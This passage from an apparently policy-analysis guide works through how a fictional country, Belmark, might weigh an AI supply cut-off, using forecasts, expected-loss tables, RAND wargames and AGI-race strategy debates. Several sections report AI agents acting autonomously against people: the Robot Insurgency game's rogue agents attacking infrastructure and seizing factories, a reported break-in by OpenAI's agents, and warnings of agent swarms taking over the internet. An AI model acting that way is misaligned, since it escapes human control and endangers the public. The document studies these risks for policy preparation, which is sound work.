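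The assessor then has to combine the answers. Suppose five forecasters, working separately so that they do not copy one another, put the yearly chance at 0.5, 1, 2, 3 and 15 percent. The median is 2 percent, but the mean is 4.3 percent because the highest answer pulls it up. Some forecasting groups average the odds instead. They multiply the five odds together and take the fifth root, which gives a chance of 2.2 percent in this example.

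The mean is the natural choice if each forecaster is equally likely to be correct, since it also averages the losses they expect. The median is safer if the highest answer may come from a misunderstanding. Before choosing, the assessor should ask the forecaster who said 15 percent to explain why. That forecaster may have misread the question, or may know something about Washington's plans that the other four do not. Everyone can then revise their answers, and the assessor may give more weight to people whose past forecasts were accurate.

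AI can now do much of this work. The Atlantic Council has given chatbots the questions from its survey about 2036, but contests whose questions have already closed provide firmer evidence. AFP reported that AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup in September 2026, the first time an AI had won the forecasting contest, which is open to people and machines. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best AI systems on questions from May to August. The professionals led by 0.26 points a question, a statistical tie. The gap was similarly small in the spring, but it had been 20 points a year before that.

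Belmark could therefore get competent forecasts on hundreds of questions cheaply and update them every week. It should be more careful with forecasts on the question it cares about most. Good forecasts of events a few months away don't show that a system can tell a 1 percent chance from a 3 percent one, because checking that would take hundreds of similar cases. AI systems may also share training data and make the same mistakes, so agreement among ten of them may be weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reasoned independently.

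### Belmark's expected loss

The small backup in Belmark's scenarios would still leave the country with most of the loss. Suppose the government now receives an offer for a full one, with machines inside Belmark and a model that engineers keep up to date. It costs $150 million a year and would prevent the whole $6 billion loss. The expected loss is the loss multiplied by its probability:

| Chance of a six-month cut-off each year | Expected loss a year | Expected loss minus cost of backup |
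|---|---|---|
| 1% | $60 million | −$90 million |
| 3% | $180 million | $30 million |
| 10% | $600 million | $450 million |

Belmark would never actually lose $60 million in a year. At a 1 percent chance it would lose nothing in most years and $6 billion in a very bad one, and the expected loss is the average over a long period. The backup is worth buying on these figures if the expected loss is larger than its cost. The point where the decision changes is:

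*break-even chance = yearly cost ÷ (loss × share of the loss that the backup prevents)*

For Belmark this is $150 million ÷ $6 billion, or 2.5 percent a year, which is about 7 percent over three years. The assessor can now ask forecasters whether the annual chance is above or below 2.5 percent, which they may be able to answer even if they could not defend an exact figure. If all five had answered between 4 and 15 percent, their disagreement would not have mattered, because every answer would have been above 2.5 percent.

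In this case, the choice between the median and the mean changes the decision. The median of the five forecasts is 2 percent, so Belmark should refuse the offer, but the mean is 4.3 percent, so it should accept. The assessor should tell the minister that the decision depends largely on one forecaster's view, and explain that view, because reporting only "about 2 percent" or "about 4 percent" would hide this.

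The other inputs can matter even more. If the backup prevented only half the loss, the break-even chance would double to 5 percent. The loss could be as low as $0.2 billion if all the lower assumptions held, which gives a break-even chance of 75 percent, or as high as $38.4 billion if all the higher ones did, which gives 0.4 percent. Belmark might therefore learn more from the one-day switch-off trial than from hiring five more forecasters.

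A finance ministry should compare how much each measure reduces the expected loss per dollar spent, because the risk with the larger expected loss is not always the better one to spend more on. On the earlier estimates, a war over Taiwan would cost Belmark between $37 billion and $138 billion. Even at a probability of 1 percent a year, the expected annual loss would be between $370 million and $1.4 billion, far more than for the cut-off. But Belmark can do little to prevent such a war, and $150 million would not replace the chips its factories need. A backup for AI services could therefore come before preparations for a war, even though the war would do much more damage.

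### Where the sum misleads

The calculation works best for harms that are moderately likely, that a country can survive, and whose size can be estimated. Several of AI's worst risks meet none of these conditions. Analysts call a situation deeply uncertain if experts cannot agree on how the world works, on the probabilities, or on what might happen. The emergence of AGI is the clearest example, because people disagree about whether it will come, what it could do and who would control it.

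For such events, the expected loss can depend heavily on a probability that nobody has evidence for. Suppose an AI-assisted pandemic cost Belmark a year's GDP, $600 billion. At a chance of 0.1 percent a year, the expected loss would be $600 million, the same as for the cut-off at 10 percent. At 0.01 percent, it would be $60 million. Nobody could tell from historical records which probability is correct, and forecasters have no practice in telling the two apart. The ministry could therefore justify a tenfold difference in spending by choosing one probability over the other.

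One loss of $600 billion would also be worse for Belmark than a hundred losses of $6 billion, but the sum treats them as equal. Belmark could borrow to cover a loss of $6 billion, or 1 percent of GDP, and recover within a few years. After losing $600 billion, a full year's output, it might be unable to borrow at all, and later growth could not make up for the deaths. A government may therefore reasonably pay more than the expected loss to avoid a catastrophe, just as a household pays more for fire insurance than the insurer expects to pay out.

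If officials will act on any probability above zero, an advocate can justify almost any spending by describing a large enough disaster. An opponent could equally invent a disaster just as terrible that the spending would cause. To guard against this, an assessor can ask for evidence for each step leading to the disaster, and compare the proposed danger with others that are about as well supported. The assessor should tell the minister if the case for preparing rests only on the size of the harm.

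Belmark's own actions may also change the probability. Washington gains less from threatening a country that has a working backup, so buying one should make a cut-off less likely. The table leaves out this benefit, and success would be hard to recognise, because after ten years without a cut-off critics could say that the government had wasted $1.5 billion. But a backup that runs on a Chinese model might provoke the dispute it was meant to guard against. The assessor should therefore ask for two forecasts, one with the backup and one without it.

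For the cut-off, Belmark can use the 2.5 percent threshold alongside the forecasts and the range of losses. For catastrophes, it would do better to set a limit on its spending and look for measures that help against several at once. For instance, hospitals that practise working without AI would be better prepared for a cut-off, a cyberattack or a war, and the government can pay for those drills without first agreeing on how likely each one is.

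## Testing assessments in simulation games

In the "Captive customer" scenario, the US government demands that Belmark drop its digital tax within 60 days, and the cabinet gives in. That ending is the assessor's guess. Real ministers might refuse or delay, and the Americans might react in ways nobody in Belmark expected. Assessors explore such exchanges through simulation games, in which people play governments or companies and respond to a developing crisis.

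Someone writing a scenario knows what every character intends, so the characters rarely misunderstand one another. Players in a game know only what their own side has learned, and they run out of time and defend their own departments. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) adds that games help analysts explore a problem before they know which factors matter or how they are related. The paper expects Washington to form much of its AGI policy in response to crises, and recommends having plans ready.

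### A RAND game, step by step

Robot Insurgency is a scenario in RAND's "Day After" series of AGI games. RAND ran it four times over two months in 2025.

Each game lasts two hours and needs no preparation. Ten to 16 players act as the Principals Committee, the cabinet-level group that advises the US president on national security, and a facilitator chairs the meeting as National Security Advisor. Players represent their department's interests but do not have to imitate the person who holds the post. The crisis takes place 12 to 18 months in the future, in a world otherwise much like the present one.

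In the first turn, an expert briefs the players on a cyberattack that has struck driverless vehicles, drones, robots, and water and power systems, and has killed 26 people in Los Angeles. Other countries report similar attacks, and nobody knows who is responsible. The players question the expert, discuss the options their staffs have prepared, and agree on what to recommend to the president.

The second turn takes place a week later. The players learn that AI agents acting on their own carried out the attack. These agents have spread around the world and started to take over factories, and they do not communicate. After the players decide what to do next, the facilitator asks them to reconsider their first decisions. Some groups also work backwards to what the government could have done before the crisis. RAND's analysts then compare the notes from all four games, looking for the judgements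 that decisions depended on and the capabilities and plans that players lacked.

In every game, the first response depended on whom the players blamed. If they blamed China, they regarded the attack as an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves around Taiwan. If they blamed terrorists, they wanted China to join a coalition against the terrorists, and if they blamed a rogue AI, they needed China's help to lock down networks quickly. A government can hardly mobilise against China and work closely with it in the same week, so a wrong guess in the first turn could rule out the right response in the second. The players found some measures that would help no matter who was responsible, such as isolating suspect data centres and strengthening the cyber defences of critical infrastructure.

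All four groups wanted to shut down infected machines, but they doubted that the government could do it, because they did not know which systems were most at risk and private companies, some of them foreign, would have to cooperate. They also wanted to attack the rogue agents but were unsure how. Their ideas ranged from cutting off a single data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They wished for backup systems and for a private channel to Beijing set up before the crisis. Only one group pointed out that the agents had probably compromised the communications the rest of the plan relied on.

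### Belief, fear and unclear authority

Players given the same facts can reach opposite conclusions. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of the exercise mentioned earlier, in which an American company claims to have built AGI while China pursues a $200 billion programme to build it within 12 months. Players who thought the first country to build AGI would gain a lasting advantage wanted aggressive action, even if it meant bypassing normal government procedures. Those more worried about the dangers of the technology would have given up some of America's lead in return for an understanding with China. An assessor advising Washington should therefore look for evidence about first-mover advantage before a crisis, because there will be little time then.

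Fear of losing an advantage had a similar effect in another RAND scenario, Cyber Surprise. American intelligence discovers a Chinese AI system that repairs software so quickly that the United States is losing its secret access to Chinese networks. Cyberattacks then hit Taiwan and American banks, manufacturers and telecoms companies, but the evidence that Beijing is responsible is inconclusive. According to *Wargaming an AGI cyber surprise*, a newsletter article about the six sessions, many players wanted to sabotage the system or use their remaining access before it disappeared, and some suggested operations to acquire the model. Yet they knew little about what the Chinese system could do, or how far comparable American models had progressed. China's repair of its own software, which first alarmed them, was also a defensive step. This is some evidence that fear alone can lead experienced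 people to consider attacking, at least when the consequences are imaginary.

In other games, players were unsure who should act, and when. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Societal Warfare Games* covers seven games about a Chinese influence campaign that exploits American anger over AI and job losses, then escalates to physical attacks on AI infrastructure. Players struggled to separate protest from foreign interference, and noticed that state and local officials might have to respond first, without clear communication with federal agencies.

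The exercises most relevant to Belmark took place in Germany, the Netherlands and France. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes how 15 to 20 senior officials in each country played a cabinet whose government had funded a fictional AI model, FlowGPT, which criminals were using for large-scale cyberattacks. The officials had no agreed threshold for a national crisis, so they spent time debating whether they were in one. They could not test the model independently and had to rely on its developer's account of the risks. Acting against the developer also meant admitting that the government had made a mistake. In the second turn, an equally capable open-weight model appeared with few safeguards, and the government's influence over FlowGPT's developer was no longer enough. Belmark's ministers would have even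 less influence, because both of their suppliers are foreign.

Players sometimes recommend measures that would be useful beyond the scenario. For *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario*, Shenk, Chessen and colleagues (2026) ran ten exercises with 119 participants about the accidental release of a virus designed with AI. The players disagreed about whether to restrict AI models or concentrate on the people who might misuse them, but their highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning, which a government would also want for natural epidemics.

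AI companies now also hold exercises. In October 2026, Tom's Hardware, citing Axios, reported that the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers were rehearsing for an incident in which a rogue AI damages critical infrastructure (*Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout*). These companies have not published findings comparable to RAND's, so governments cannot easily learn from the exercises.

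### When the players cause the crisis

The players in Robot Insurgency all advise one president about a crisis that RAND wrote. In Intelligence Rising, which a group of academics has been developing since 2019, teams play competing governments and AI companies, and their decisions create the crisis. The teams play with cards and dice, choosing how to develop AI and treat their rivals, while a facilitator works out the consequences. TIME's *The Race for Artificial General Intelligence Poses New Risks* describes a game in Paris with 12 former officials, academics and AI researchers. An hour in, the American team blocked all chip exports to China, and the moderator announced that this had made an invasion of Taiwan more likely.

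*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) describes twelve recurring patterns, based on what facilitators saw in 43 games between 2020 and 2024. Races between teams made the simulated world less stable, for example, and companies' interests often conflicted with those of their governments. Teams made international agreements but had trouble keeping them. No team delayed the deployment of an AI system because of safety concerns.

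That last result is unlikely to be due to chance. If a team delayed in 7 percent of such games, there would be only about a 4 percent chance of seeing no delay in 43. But the result may not hold for real leaders. Gruetzemacher and colleagues caution that facilitators may be biased, that the players were not a representative group, and that people may act differently in a role than in office. Players also don't have to live with the consequences of a disaster they cause in the game. The rules determine how much a team loses by waiting, and if that loss is large, few teams will delay.

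Axios' *Seeing the future of AI* (2025) went further than these cautions allow by claiming that the project "validates growing alarm" about reckless competition. The games show how a race could lead sensible people to take risks, but they cannot confirm that governments and companies are in such a race, because the designers built one into the rules.

### Small samples and scripts

One game is enough to reveal a missing plan. If the health minister and the interior minister each think the other can order hospitals onto a backup, the government has a problem, even if the next ten groups never mention it. The same applies to the compromised communications that one group thought of. A few games can't establish a probability, however. Suppose Belmark's cabinet gives in to Washington in three games out of four. If each group were equally likely to give in or hold out, at least three of four would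 still give in 31 percent of the time. Four hundred games would produce a more precise figure, but only for how these players respond to this script. They would not measure how likely Washington is to make the threat, since every game starts with it.

RAND's designers accept this limit. Girven, who works on the games, describes their purpose as "not prediction but preparedness". By October 2025, RAND had run 52 games across nine scenarios, an average of fewer than six per scenario. Smith and colleagues plan to wait for many more runs of each scenario before judging which policies are best.

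Adding up the published totals would probably count some games twice. RAND's *Infinite Potential—Insights on Economic and Societal Impacts Across Two Scenarios* and *Infinite Potential—Insights On Artificial Intelligence Loss of Control Across Five Scenarios* each draw on 26 games, but both include the scenario called Business and Civil Society, and their dates overlap.

Players' backgrounds can vary widely between games. All 11 players in one Robot Insurgency game had served in government, but only one of 12 had in another, where nine were junior analysts. Smith and colleagues wanted varied groups because nobody yet knows which kinds of experience matter most for AGI. Varied groups are good for collecting ideas, but their results are a poor guide to what a real cabinet would do.

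A game's script can also steer players. In Robot Insurgency, the rogue agents appear in the second turn whatever the players recommended in the first, so no group can find out whether an early shutdown would have stopped them. RAND made small changes between runs, but the fixed script still lets it compare how different groups handle nearly the same facts. Intelligence Rising lets players change the course of events, but gives the facilitator more influence. For example, a player in Paris who concluded that chip bans lead to war had picked up the moderator's opinion.

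Organisers can also choose a game's lesson in advance. RAND designed its games to find out what information, capabilities and plans players lack, and its notetakers listen for these, so it is unsurprising that the resulting reports recommend new capabilities and plans. A group that thought existing arrangements were good enough would have little to contribute. Smith and colleagues also say they chose to emphasise loss of control because the danger could be very large, even though its form is unclear. As a remedy, they propose giving future players the capabilities that earlier ones asked for, such as rapid attribution of attacks, and having them criticise plans written in advance. This would be a much better test because a favoured recommendation could fail.

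*How wargaming can help us prepare for modern crises* (The Conversation, 2025) reports that researchers outside RAND also want more careful experiments. It describes a RAND Europe game about regulating AI in health care, in which players usually agreed within minutes. They may have agreed quickly because the answer was obvious, or because none of them had a reason to object.

Someone also has to play the other side convincingly. In RAND's Robot Insurgency games, nobody plays China, so its behaviour comes from the script and from what the American side imagines. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* describes an exercise about Chinese AGI in which some participants represented China. The National Security Institute's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a game about defending the Arctic in which an AI system played Russia against defence attachés from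 NATO countries. The attachés and outside specialists on Russia then judged how realistic the system's behaviour was, and agreed on only some points. They served as judges in place of Russian officials, whom the organisers could not invite.

### Belmark plays the ultimatum

Belmark's assessor can avoid some of these faults by using two rooms. Senior civil servants play the cabinet in one, and former American officials, former employees of the two suppliers and a China specialist play the outside world in the other. Each group learns only what the other tells it, deliberately or by accident. The assessor runs the game four times, twice with the small backup in place and twice without it, and changes nothing else.

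Suppose that in the first game the foreign minister quietly asks Beijing about buying chips, as a precaution. The American players hear of it, conclude that Belmark is changing sides, and shorten the deadline from 60 days to 30. In the debrief, they say they would have accepted a one-year suspension of the tax, which the cabinet never thought to offer. The civil servants also discover that no law specifies who may order hospitals to switch to the backup. Belmark can settle that within weeks, and it can decide now to warn Washington before approaching Beijing.

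If the cabinet surrenders in both games without the backup and in only one of the two with it, the assessor still can't tell the minister that the backup halves the chance of surrender, because two games of each kind are far too few. The players' reasons are more useful. If the cabinet that held out did so because the backup would keep emergency departments open, the government should connect those departments to it first.

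The game can make the forecasters reconsider the chance that a dispute leads to a cut-off, which is one step in their estimate. Suppose in one game a supplier's lawyers, afraid of American penalties, withdraw the service two weeks before the deadline, although Washington has not ordered it. A forecaster who had considered only government orders would then have reason to revise that figure. But the game can't show whether the yearly chance of a six-month cut-off is above 2.5 percent, the level at which a full backup pays for itself.

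## Turning an assessment into foreign-policy advice

Belmark's assessor now has a loss estimate, five forecasts and the notes from four games, and must advise the minister on what to do. The advice depends partly on how much it matters which country builds AGI first. Two assessors who agree on all of this evidence can still disagree about that, and so give opposite advice. Belmark should stay close to the likely winner if the first country to build AGI will dominate the rest, but avoid committing itself to one country if others will soon catch up.

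The same belief matters to the great powers. In a mathematical model of the AGI race, RAND assumes that governments decide whether to accelerate by weighing the perceived benefits of moving first against the perceived risks. Players in RAND's Two Moonshots game wanted the US government to be able to judge quickly whether AGI would bring a durable advantage.

### The argument for being first

The argument that a state must race to be first has three premises: AGI gives decisive power to whoever controls it, a lead in AI lasts, and the leader can use its advantage before rivals respond.

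Decisive power means enough superiority to take control of other states, for instance by overwhelming their armed forces. AGI might provide it by doing most kinds of work, including research, so that a country with many AGI systems would pull far ahead in technology and then in weapons. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) compares a state with sole possession of superintelligence to the conquistadors facing the Aztecs. Such a state might locate every nuclear submarine or build a missile defence that works. OpenAI cites a milder precedent, the marine chronometer. This navigation clock, made for commercial shipping, let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them.

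The best objection comes from the political scientist James Fearon, who argues in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that AGI is unlikely to free any state from the danger that an enemy will destroy its cities with nuclear weapons. A disarming strike would need an enormous number of things to go right at the first attempt, with no realistic way to test it beforehand. The defender could also cut its command systems off from outside networks, choose its moves by tossing coins, or smuggle small nuclear devices into the attacker's country in advance. Fearon has no answer to an AGI that could brainwash a country's leaders, but he thinks people cannot usefully discuss policy if they may credit AGI with any power the laws of physics allow.

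This is a strong argument against panic in Washington or Beijing, but a much weaker one for Belmark, which has no nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues also describe "subnuclear dominance", in which a state could subdue others without upsetting the nuclear balance, perhaps with a cyberweapon that suddenly destroys their infrastructure.

The argument that a lead would last depends on AI speeding up AI research. Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working about 100 times as fast as a person. Even if the overall speed-up were only tenfold, a decade of progress would take a year. A country eight months ahead could then make 80 months of progress, measured at the old pace, before its rival's own speed-up began.

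Washington might also be able to lengthen the lead by cracking down on distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the outputs of American ones. In the Freeman Spogli Institute's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a speaker from an American developer puts the lead at six to nine months and thinks it could be about 18 without distillation. The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington* reports that Anthropic has accused three Chinese companies of using roughly 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, a speaker named McGuire argues that China is relying more on American technology just to keep its present position. American developers have a commercial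 interest in this view, since a crackdown on distillation would protect their products.

So far, however, Chinese laboratories have stayed close behind American ones at a fraction of the cost, according to AI Frontiers' *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, which considers a sustained, decisive American lead unlikely. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) argue that catching up may be easier than leading because each advance at the frontier may cost more than the last, while followers can distil or steal existing models. They rate AI companies' computer security at level two or three on a five-level scale, where only level five would keep out a determined and well-resourced state.

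They also ask how big a lead would have to be to be decisive. A country whose AI had reached level 30 on some scale might dominate a country at level 15 but not one at level 29. An eight-month lead would therefore be decisive only if AI improved by many levels in eight months. AI already does a growing share of research at the leading developers, but this has not opened such a gap. That is evidence against a runaway lead so far, although the gap might also look small just before a runaway lead began.

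The remaining premise, that the leader can act in time, is most plausible in cyberspace. A new ability to break into networks needs no factories, and rivals may not know that it exists. Most other weapons take time to build. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that military strength still depends on large numbers of weapons such as drones, and that progress in robotics has been comparatively slow. While the leader builds these weapons, rivals could sabotage the project or bomb its data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that protecting data centres by building them deep underground would make construction take three to five times as long.

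This premise is also hard to reconcile with the claim that AGI is decisive, because rivals have more reason to attack first the more decisive they expect AGI to be.

### Whether a state must race

Even if all three premises were true, racing might not be the best response. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum represent the case for racing as a Prisoner's Dilemma. The table shows one state's payoffs, where higher numbers are better:

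| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State holds back | 3 | 0 |
| State races | 4 | 2 |

A state does better by racing, whatever its rival does. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum then lower the payoff from 2 to 1 when both states race, because a race leaves less time for safety research and makes preventive war more likely. Racing is still the better choice, because 1 is more than the 0 a state gets if only its rival races. Even if technical progress made AI do what its developers intend, a government or group could still misuse it.

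Their case therefore depends on whether a state can influence its rival. Suppose the rival is certain to race if the state does. Racing is then worth 1. Holding back is worth 3 × (1 − *q*), where *q* is the chance that the rival races anyway, so holding back is better if *q* is below two thirds. With the original payoff of 2, *q* would have to be below one half. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against relying on the exact numbers, but the calculation shows that an adviser to Washington needs to find out how Beijing would respond to American restraint. If both sides racing would be worse than losing, for instance because it might end in human extinction, holding back could be right even against a rival certain to race.

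Some evidence suggests that China is not racing for AGI in the way the argument assumes. JPMorganChase describes the American strategy as a bet that frontier capability brings an unassailable advantage, and the Chinese strategy as a bet on adoption, scale and AI in physical systems. But China could change course, and an American sprint for AGI would give it a reason to do so.

Sarah Kreps, writing in the same collection as Fearon, offers a reason for speed that does not depend on winning. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period when nobody knows how close rivals are to AGI, so a faster and more transparent race might be safer. Miles Brundage, another contributor, argues that speed leads companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Brundage's argument is the stronger one if competition also makes developers more secretive, because Kreps's proposal depends on openness.

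### Keeping the American lead

Segal advises Washington to preserve its lead in AI by building strong relationships with the leading developers and regulating in a way that supports innovation. He favours close ties mainly because the developers know their own systems best. The American lead is large by some measures. In May 2025 the United States had about 75 percent of the world's AI computing performance and China had 15 percent.

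People who share this goal disagree about how to treat China. Anthropic wants tighter chip controls and penalties for distillation. American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* says that trying to slow China will probably backfire, and recommends low regulation, competitive taxes and trade partnerships. A RAND newsletter article, *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, accepts that a first-mover advantage may not be decisive but still supports strict export controls.

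The main objection is that a government relying on companies for information may also adopt their interests. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports that in 2021 a national commission on AI called for the Pentagon to spend five times as much on AI and for closer ties with commercial suppliers. Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, chaired the commission, and many of its members came from the industry.

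The danger became more pressing in September 2026, when Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower AI development, citing the July break-in by OpenAI's agents. He warned that a more capable swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to 12 months, according to The Straits Times' *Are we losing control of AI?*. *Is AI really getting out of control?* (Krasodomski, 2026), published by the British institute Chatham House, urged readers to take Anthropic's warning seriously but not to let it justify entrenching American companies or escalating rivalry with Beijing. Safety rules could have both effects. If only the largest developers could afford to comply, Belmark would have fewer suppliers to choose from. If the rules exempted anything that helped America stay ahead of China, they would do little to slow the race.

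Segal would answer that close ties need not mean deference. He wants a predictable balance of power between the companies and the state, and acknowledges that none exists yet. A government would be better able to achieve that balance if its own staff could test the models.

The strategy also looks different from Beijing. *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026), published in the official Chinese newspaper Science and Technology Daily, discusses Anthropic's two scenarios for 2028. It objects that Anthropic is a technology company, not a think tank specialising in international affairs, and has taken on the role of an adviser instead of concentrating on innovation. Anthropic's commercial interest is a good reason to check its claims, though the newspaper has a national interest of its own. The article does not address the merits of the proposals, so it does not show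 that they are wrong. It is still useful to an assessor as a sign that at least some Chinese readers will see American safety arguments as an attempt to hold their country back.

### Surviving the transition

Frelinger and Mueller's "AGI Rideout" strategy would make America's AI industry harder to disrupt and develop ways to counter new AI-enabled weapons quickly, rather than try to win the race or slow it down. They draw on the measures that stabilised the Cold War's nuclear rivalry, when each superpower protected its forces so that the other had little to gain by striking first. Washington would have less reason to attack a rival's AGI project if the resulting AGI could not cripple the United States, and a rival would gain less by sabotaging American data centres if they could recover.

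*Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), an anonymous blog post, criticises the strategy in detail. It describes proposals for a new response agency and an AI intelligence centre, and doubts the claim that the programme would be relatively cheap. Its most serious objection is that AGI, unlike nuclear weapons, might improve itself, so a country could protect its data centres perfectly and still fall so far behind that it no longer mattered.

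Resilience would be a poor answer to a runaway lead, but the United States could pursue it without giving up its place at the frontier of AI development. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) makes resilience and risk management core parts of a competitive strategy. At Belmark's scale, for example, a hospital with a working backup can adopt AI for more of its work without risking a total shutdown. However, money spent on spare capacity cannot pay for new models.

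### Threatening to disrupt a rival

Hendrycks and colleagues think that superintelligence could give one state a monopoly on power, but that its rivals would stop it first. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state that sought dominance would expect others to disable its project. Rivals could begin with spying and covert sabotage, such as corrupting a model during training, then move to open cyberattacks on cooling or power systems. They could go further and launch missile strikes on data centres, though Hendrycks and colleagues think this would probably be unnecessary.

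*Superintelligence Strategy* prefers this standoff to two other policies. It argues that satellites would detect a secret American crash programme, and that China would not wait for it to succeed. It also argues that a voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities that would trigger the pause, and because nobody could verify compliance. The great powers are already in a MAIM standoff, it argues, so governments should make it safer by stating in advance what they would attack, building data centres far from cities and accepting inspections.

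*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay in RAND's newsletter on AGI, rejects a world in which great powers threaten to attack each other to enforce limits on AI. It proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Such threats would be hard to use in practice, partly because spies would have to recognise a bid for dominance in time without mistaking ordinary work for one. Suppose 5 percent of large projects are real bids, and intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of those but also wrongly flag 10 percent of the harmless ones. Of 1,000 projects, they would correctly flag 45 and wrongly flag 95. If every flagged project were attacked, about two thirds of the attacks would hit a harmless one, and any of them could start a war.

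Hendrycks and colleagues can reply that inspections would help. If the share of false alarms fell to 1 percent, agencies would wrongly accuse only nine or ten projects, and more than 80 percent of their accusations would be correct. They suggest that AI systems could inspect code on site and report only whether a project complied, so that no human inspector learned its secrets. Inspections would make the strategy much safer, but it would then depend on verification, and they objected to a moratorium because it lacked that kind of verification.

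### Negotiating limits

Brundage wants governments to agree on basic safety and security standards and check that developers follow them. His proposal relies on advanced chips being a chokepoint. Inspectors could record where the chips are and require owners to account for their use, leaving little "dark compute" whose purpose nobody knows. A country that broke the rules might lose access to new chips or face tariffs, and could have its existing chips switched off remotely.

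Verification is hard because civilian and military AI can be almost identical. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, also in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, call this an arms control "dead zone", since inspectors would need to see both military and commercial secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military systems recognisable, for example with special hardware or verifiable watermarks. Companies might join to win government contracts. These markers could reduce some misunderstandings, but they would not stop a civilian laboratory from building AGI that an army later used.

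Chatham House (2026) raised a more immediate, political objection in March, arguing that the present political economy of AI makes international coordination close to impossible. It advised states and companies to prepare for an AI-driven crisis and work out how to coordinate afterwards. But that advice is also a reason to start some of the work now. Brundage notes that earlier arms control agreements took years of research and negotiation, and a government that began designing inspections only after a disaster would probably be too late to use the opportunity.

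RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, by a former British defence secretary, proposes a stricter limit. It argues that Britain can control its own AI only if superintelligence is prohibited. Middle powers can help write such rules but cannot enforce them alone. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) recommends that Britain use its G20 presidency to seek safeguards against losing control of AI, and adds that it needs the United States and China to agree. Cass-Beggs and da Mota advise other governments to lay the foundations for agreements that the leading powers could join later.

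### Choices for middle powers

A country like Belmark cannot race for AGI or credibly threaten a superpower's data centres. It can align with one power, diversify its suppliers, pool resources with similar countries, or combine these approaches.

Alignment gives a country access to the best models at little initial cost. The writer Sebastian Mallaby, interviewed in Chatham House's *We are at a moment of peril with AI* (2026), thinks Europe will have to follow America's lead. But an ally can use its customers' dependence against them, which is what worries Belmark's minister. A written guarantee of access would help, but Washington could break it. It would therefore be worth more if Belmark also had a backup.

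Diversifying reduces the power of any single supplier, but it will be harder if the market splits. In a commentary summarised by Singapore Management University, Chen Liang considers it highly probable that the United States and China will both require critical infrastructure to use only domestic language models. If Washington asked its allies to exclude Chinese models too, Belmark might have to choose between its backup and its alliance. Storing an open-weight model in advance would preserve an emergency option, but would not settle that political question.

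Pooling backup capacity can reduce costs. Segal and RAND both doubt that middle powers can escape dependence, but a shared emergency service is a much smaller project than a shared frontier developer. If six countries like Belmark shared enough backup capacity for two of them, at $150 million a year for each country's worth, the total would be $300 million a year, or $50 million each. Each country would then break even if the annual chance of a cut-off were about 0.8 percent, rather than 2.5 percent. The arrangement works well if the countries' disputes with Washington arise independently. If a new American policy cut off all six at once, each would have only a third of the capacity it needed, and the country hosting the machines might serve its own hospitals first.

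### A page for Belmark's minister

The minister needs a recommendation that specifies the decision, the options and their drawbacks. It should also distinguish likelihood (the chance of the event) from confidence, which depends on the quality of the evidence. An assessor can be highly confident that a coin has a 50 percent chance of landing heads, but have little confidence in a 2 percent estimate for an unprecedented cut-off.

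At that 2 percent, the full backup would prevent an average loss of $120 million a year and cost $150 million. The difference is $30 million, or $1 a year for each of Belmark's 30 million people. The assessor thinks this is a reasonable price for keeping hospitals open and making threats less effective, neither of which the loss estimate includes. The page might read:

> We must decide whether to pay for a backup before our main AI contracts come up for renewal. We recommend buying the full backup for one year, with a right to renew, if it passes a one-day test in three hospitals and a bank. We also recommend connecting emergency departments first, settling now who may order hospitals to switch, informing Washington before we install a Chinese model, and keeping in reserve an offer to suspend the digital tax for a year. In a six-month cut-off costing $6 billion, the full backup would save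 up to $6 billion and a small one about $2 billion; they cost $150 million and $100 million a year. A national data centre would cost $3 billion and save nothing until it is finished, probably more than three years from now. Having no backup would cost nothing and save nothing. We put the likelihood of a cut-off at about 2 percent a year. Our five forecasters ranged from 0.5 to 15 percent, and the one with the highest estimate expects Washington to demand that allies reduce their trade with China. We have high confidence that our hospitals could not switch in time today. We have low confidence in the likelihood, because no ally has suffered a long cut-off, and in the loss, which could be anywhere from $0.2 billion to $38 billion. If the test showed that the full backup would prevent less than three quarters of the loss, we would recommend the small one. We would reconsider renewal if Washington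 gave us a binding guarantee of access, and extend the contract to three years if it started to require licences for AI sales to foreign governments. If open-weight models fell more than a year behind on our hospitals' own tests, we would seek a guarantee of access, even if that meant giving up the digital tax.

The three-quarters threshold is the point at which the two backups have the same net cost, given a 2 percent chance. A full backup that prevented three quarters of the loss would save an average of $90 million a year, and the small backup would save $40 million. Each would cost $60 million more than it saved.

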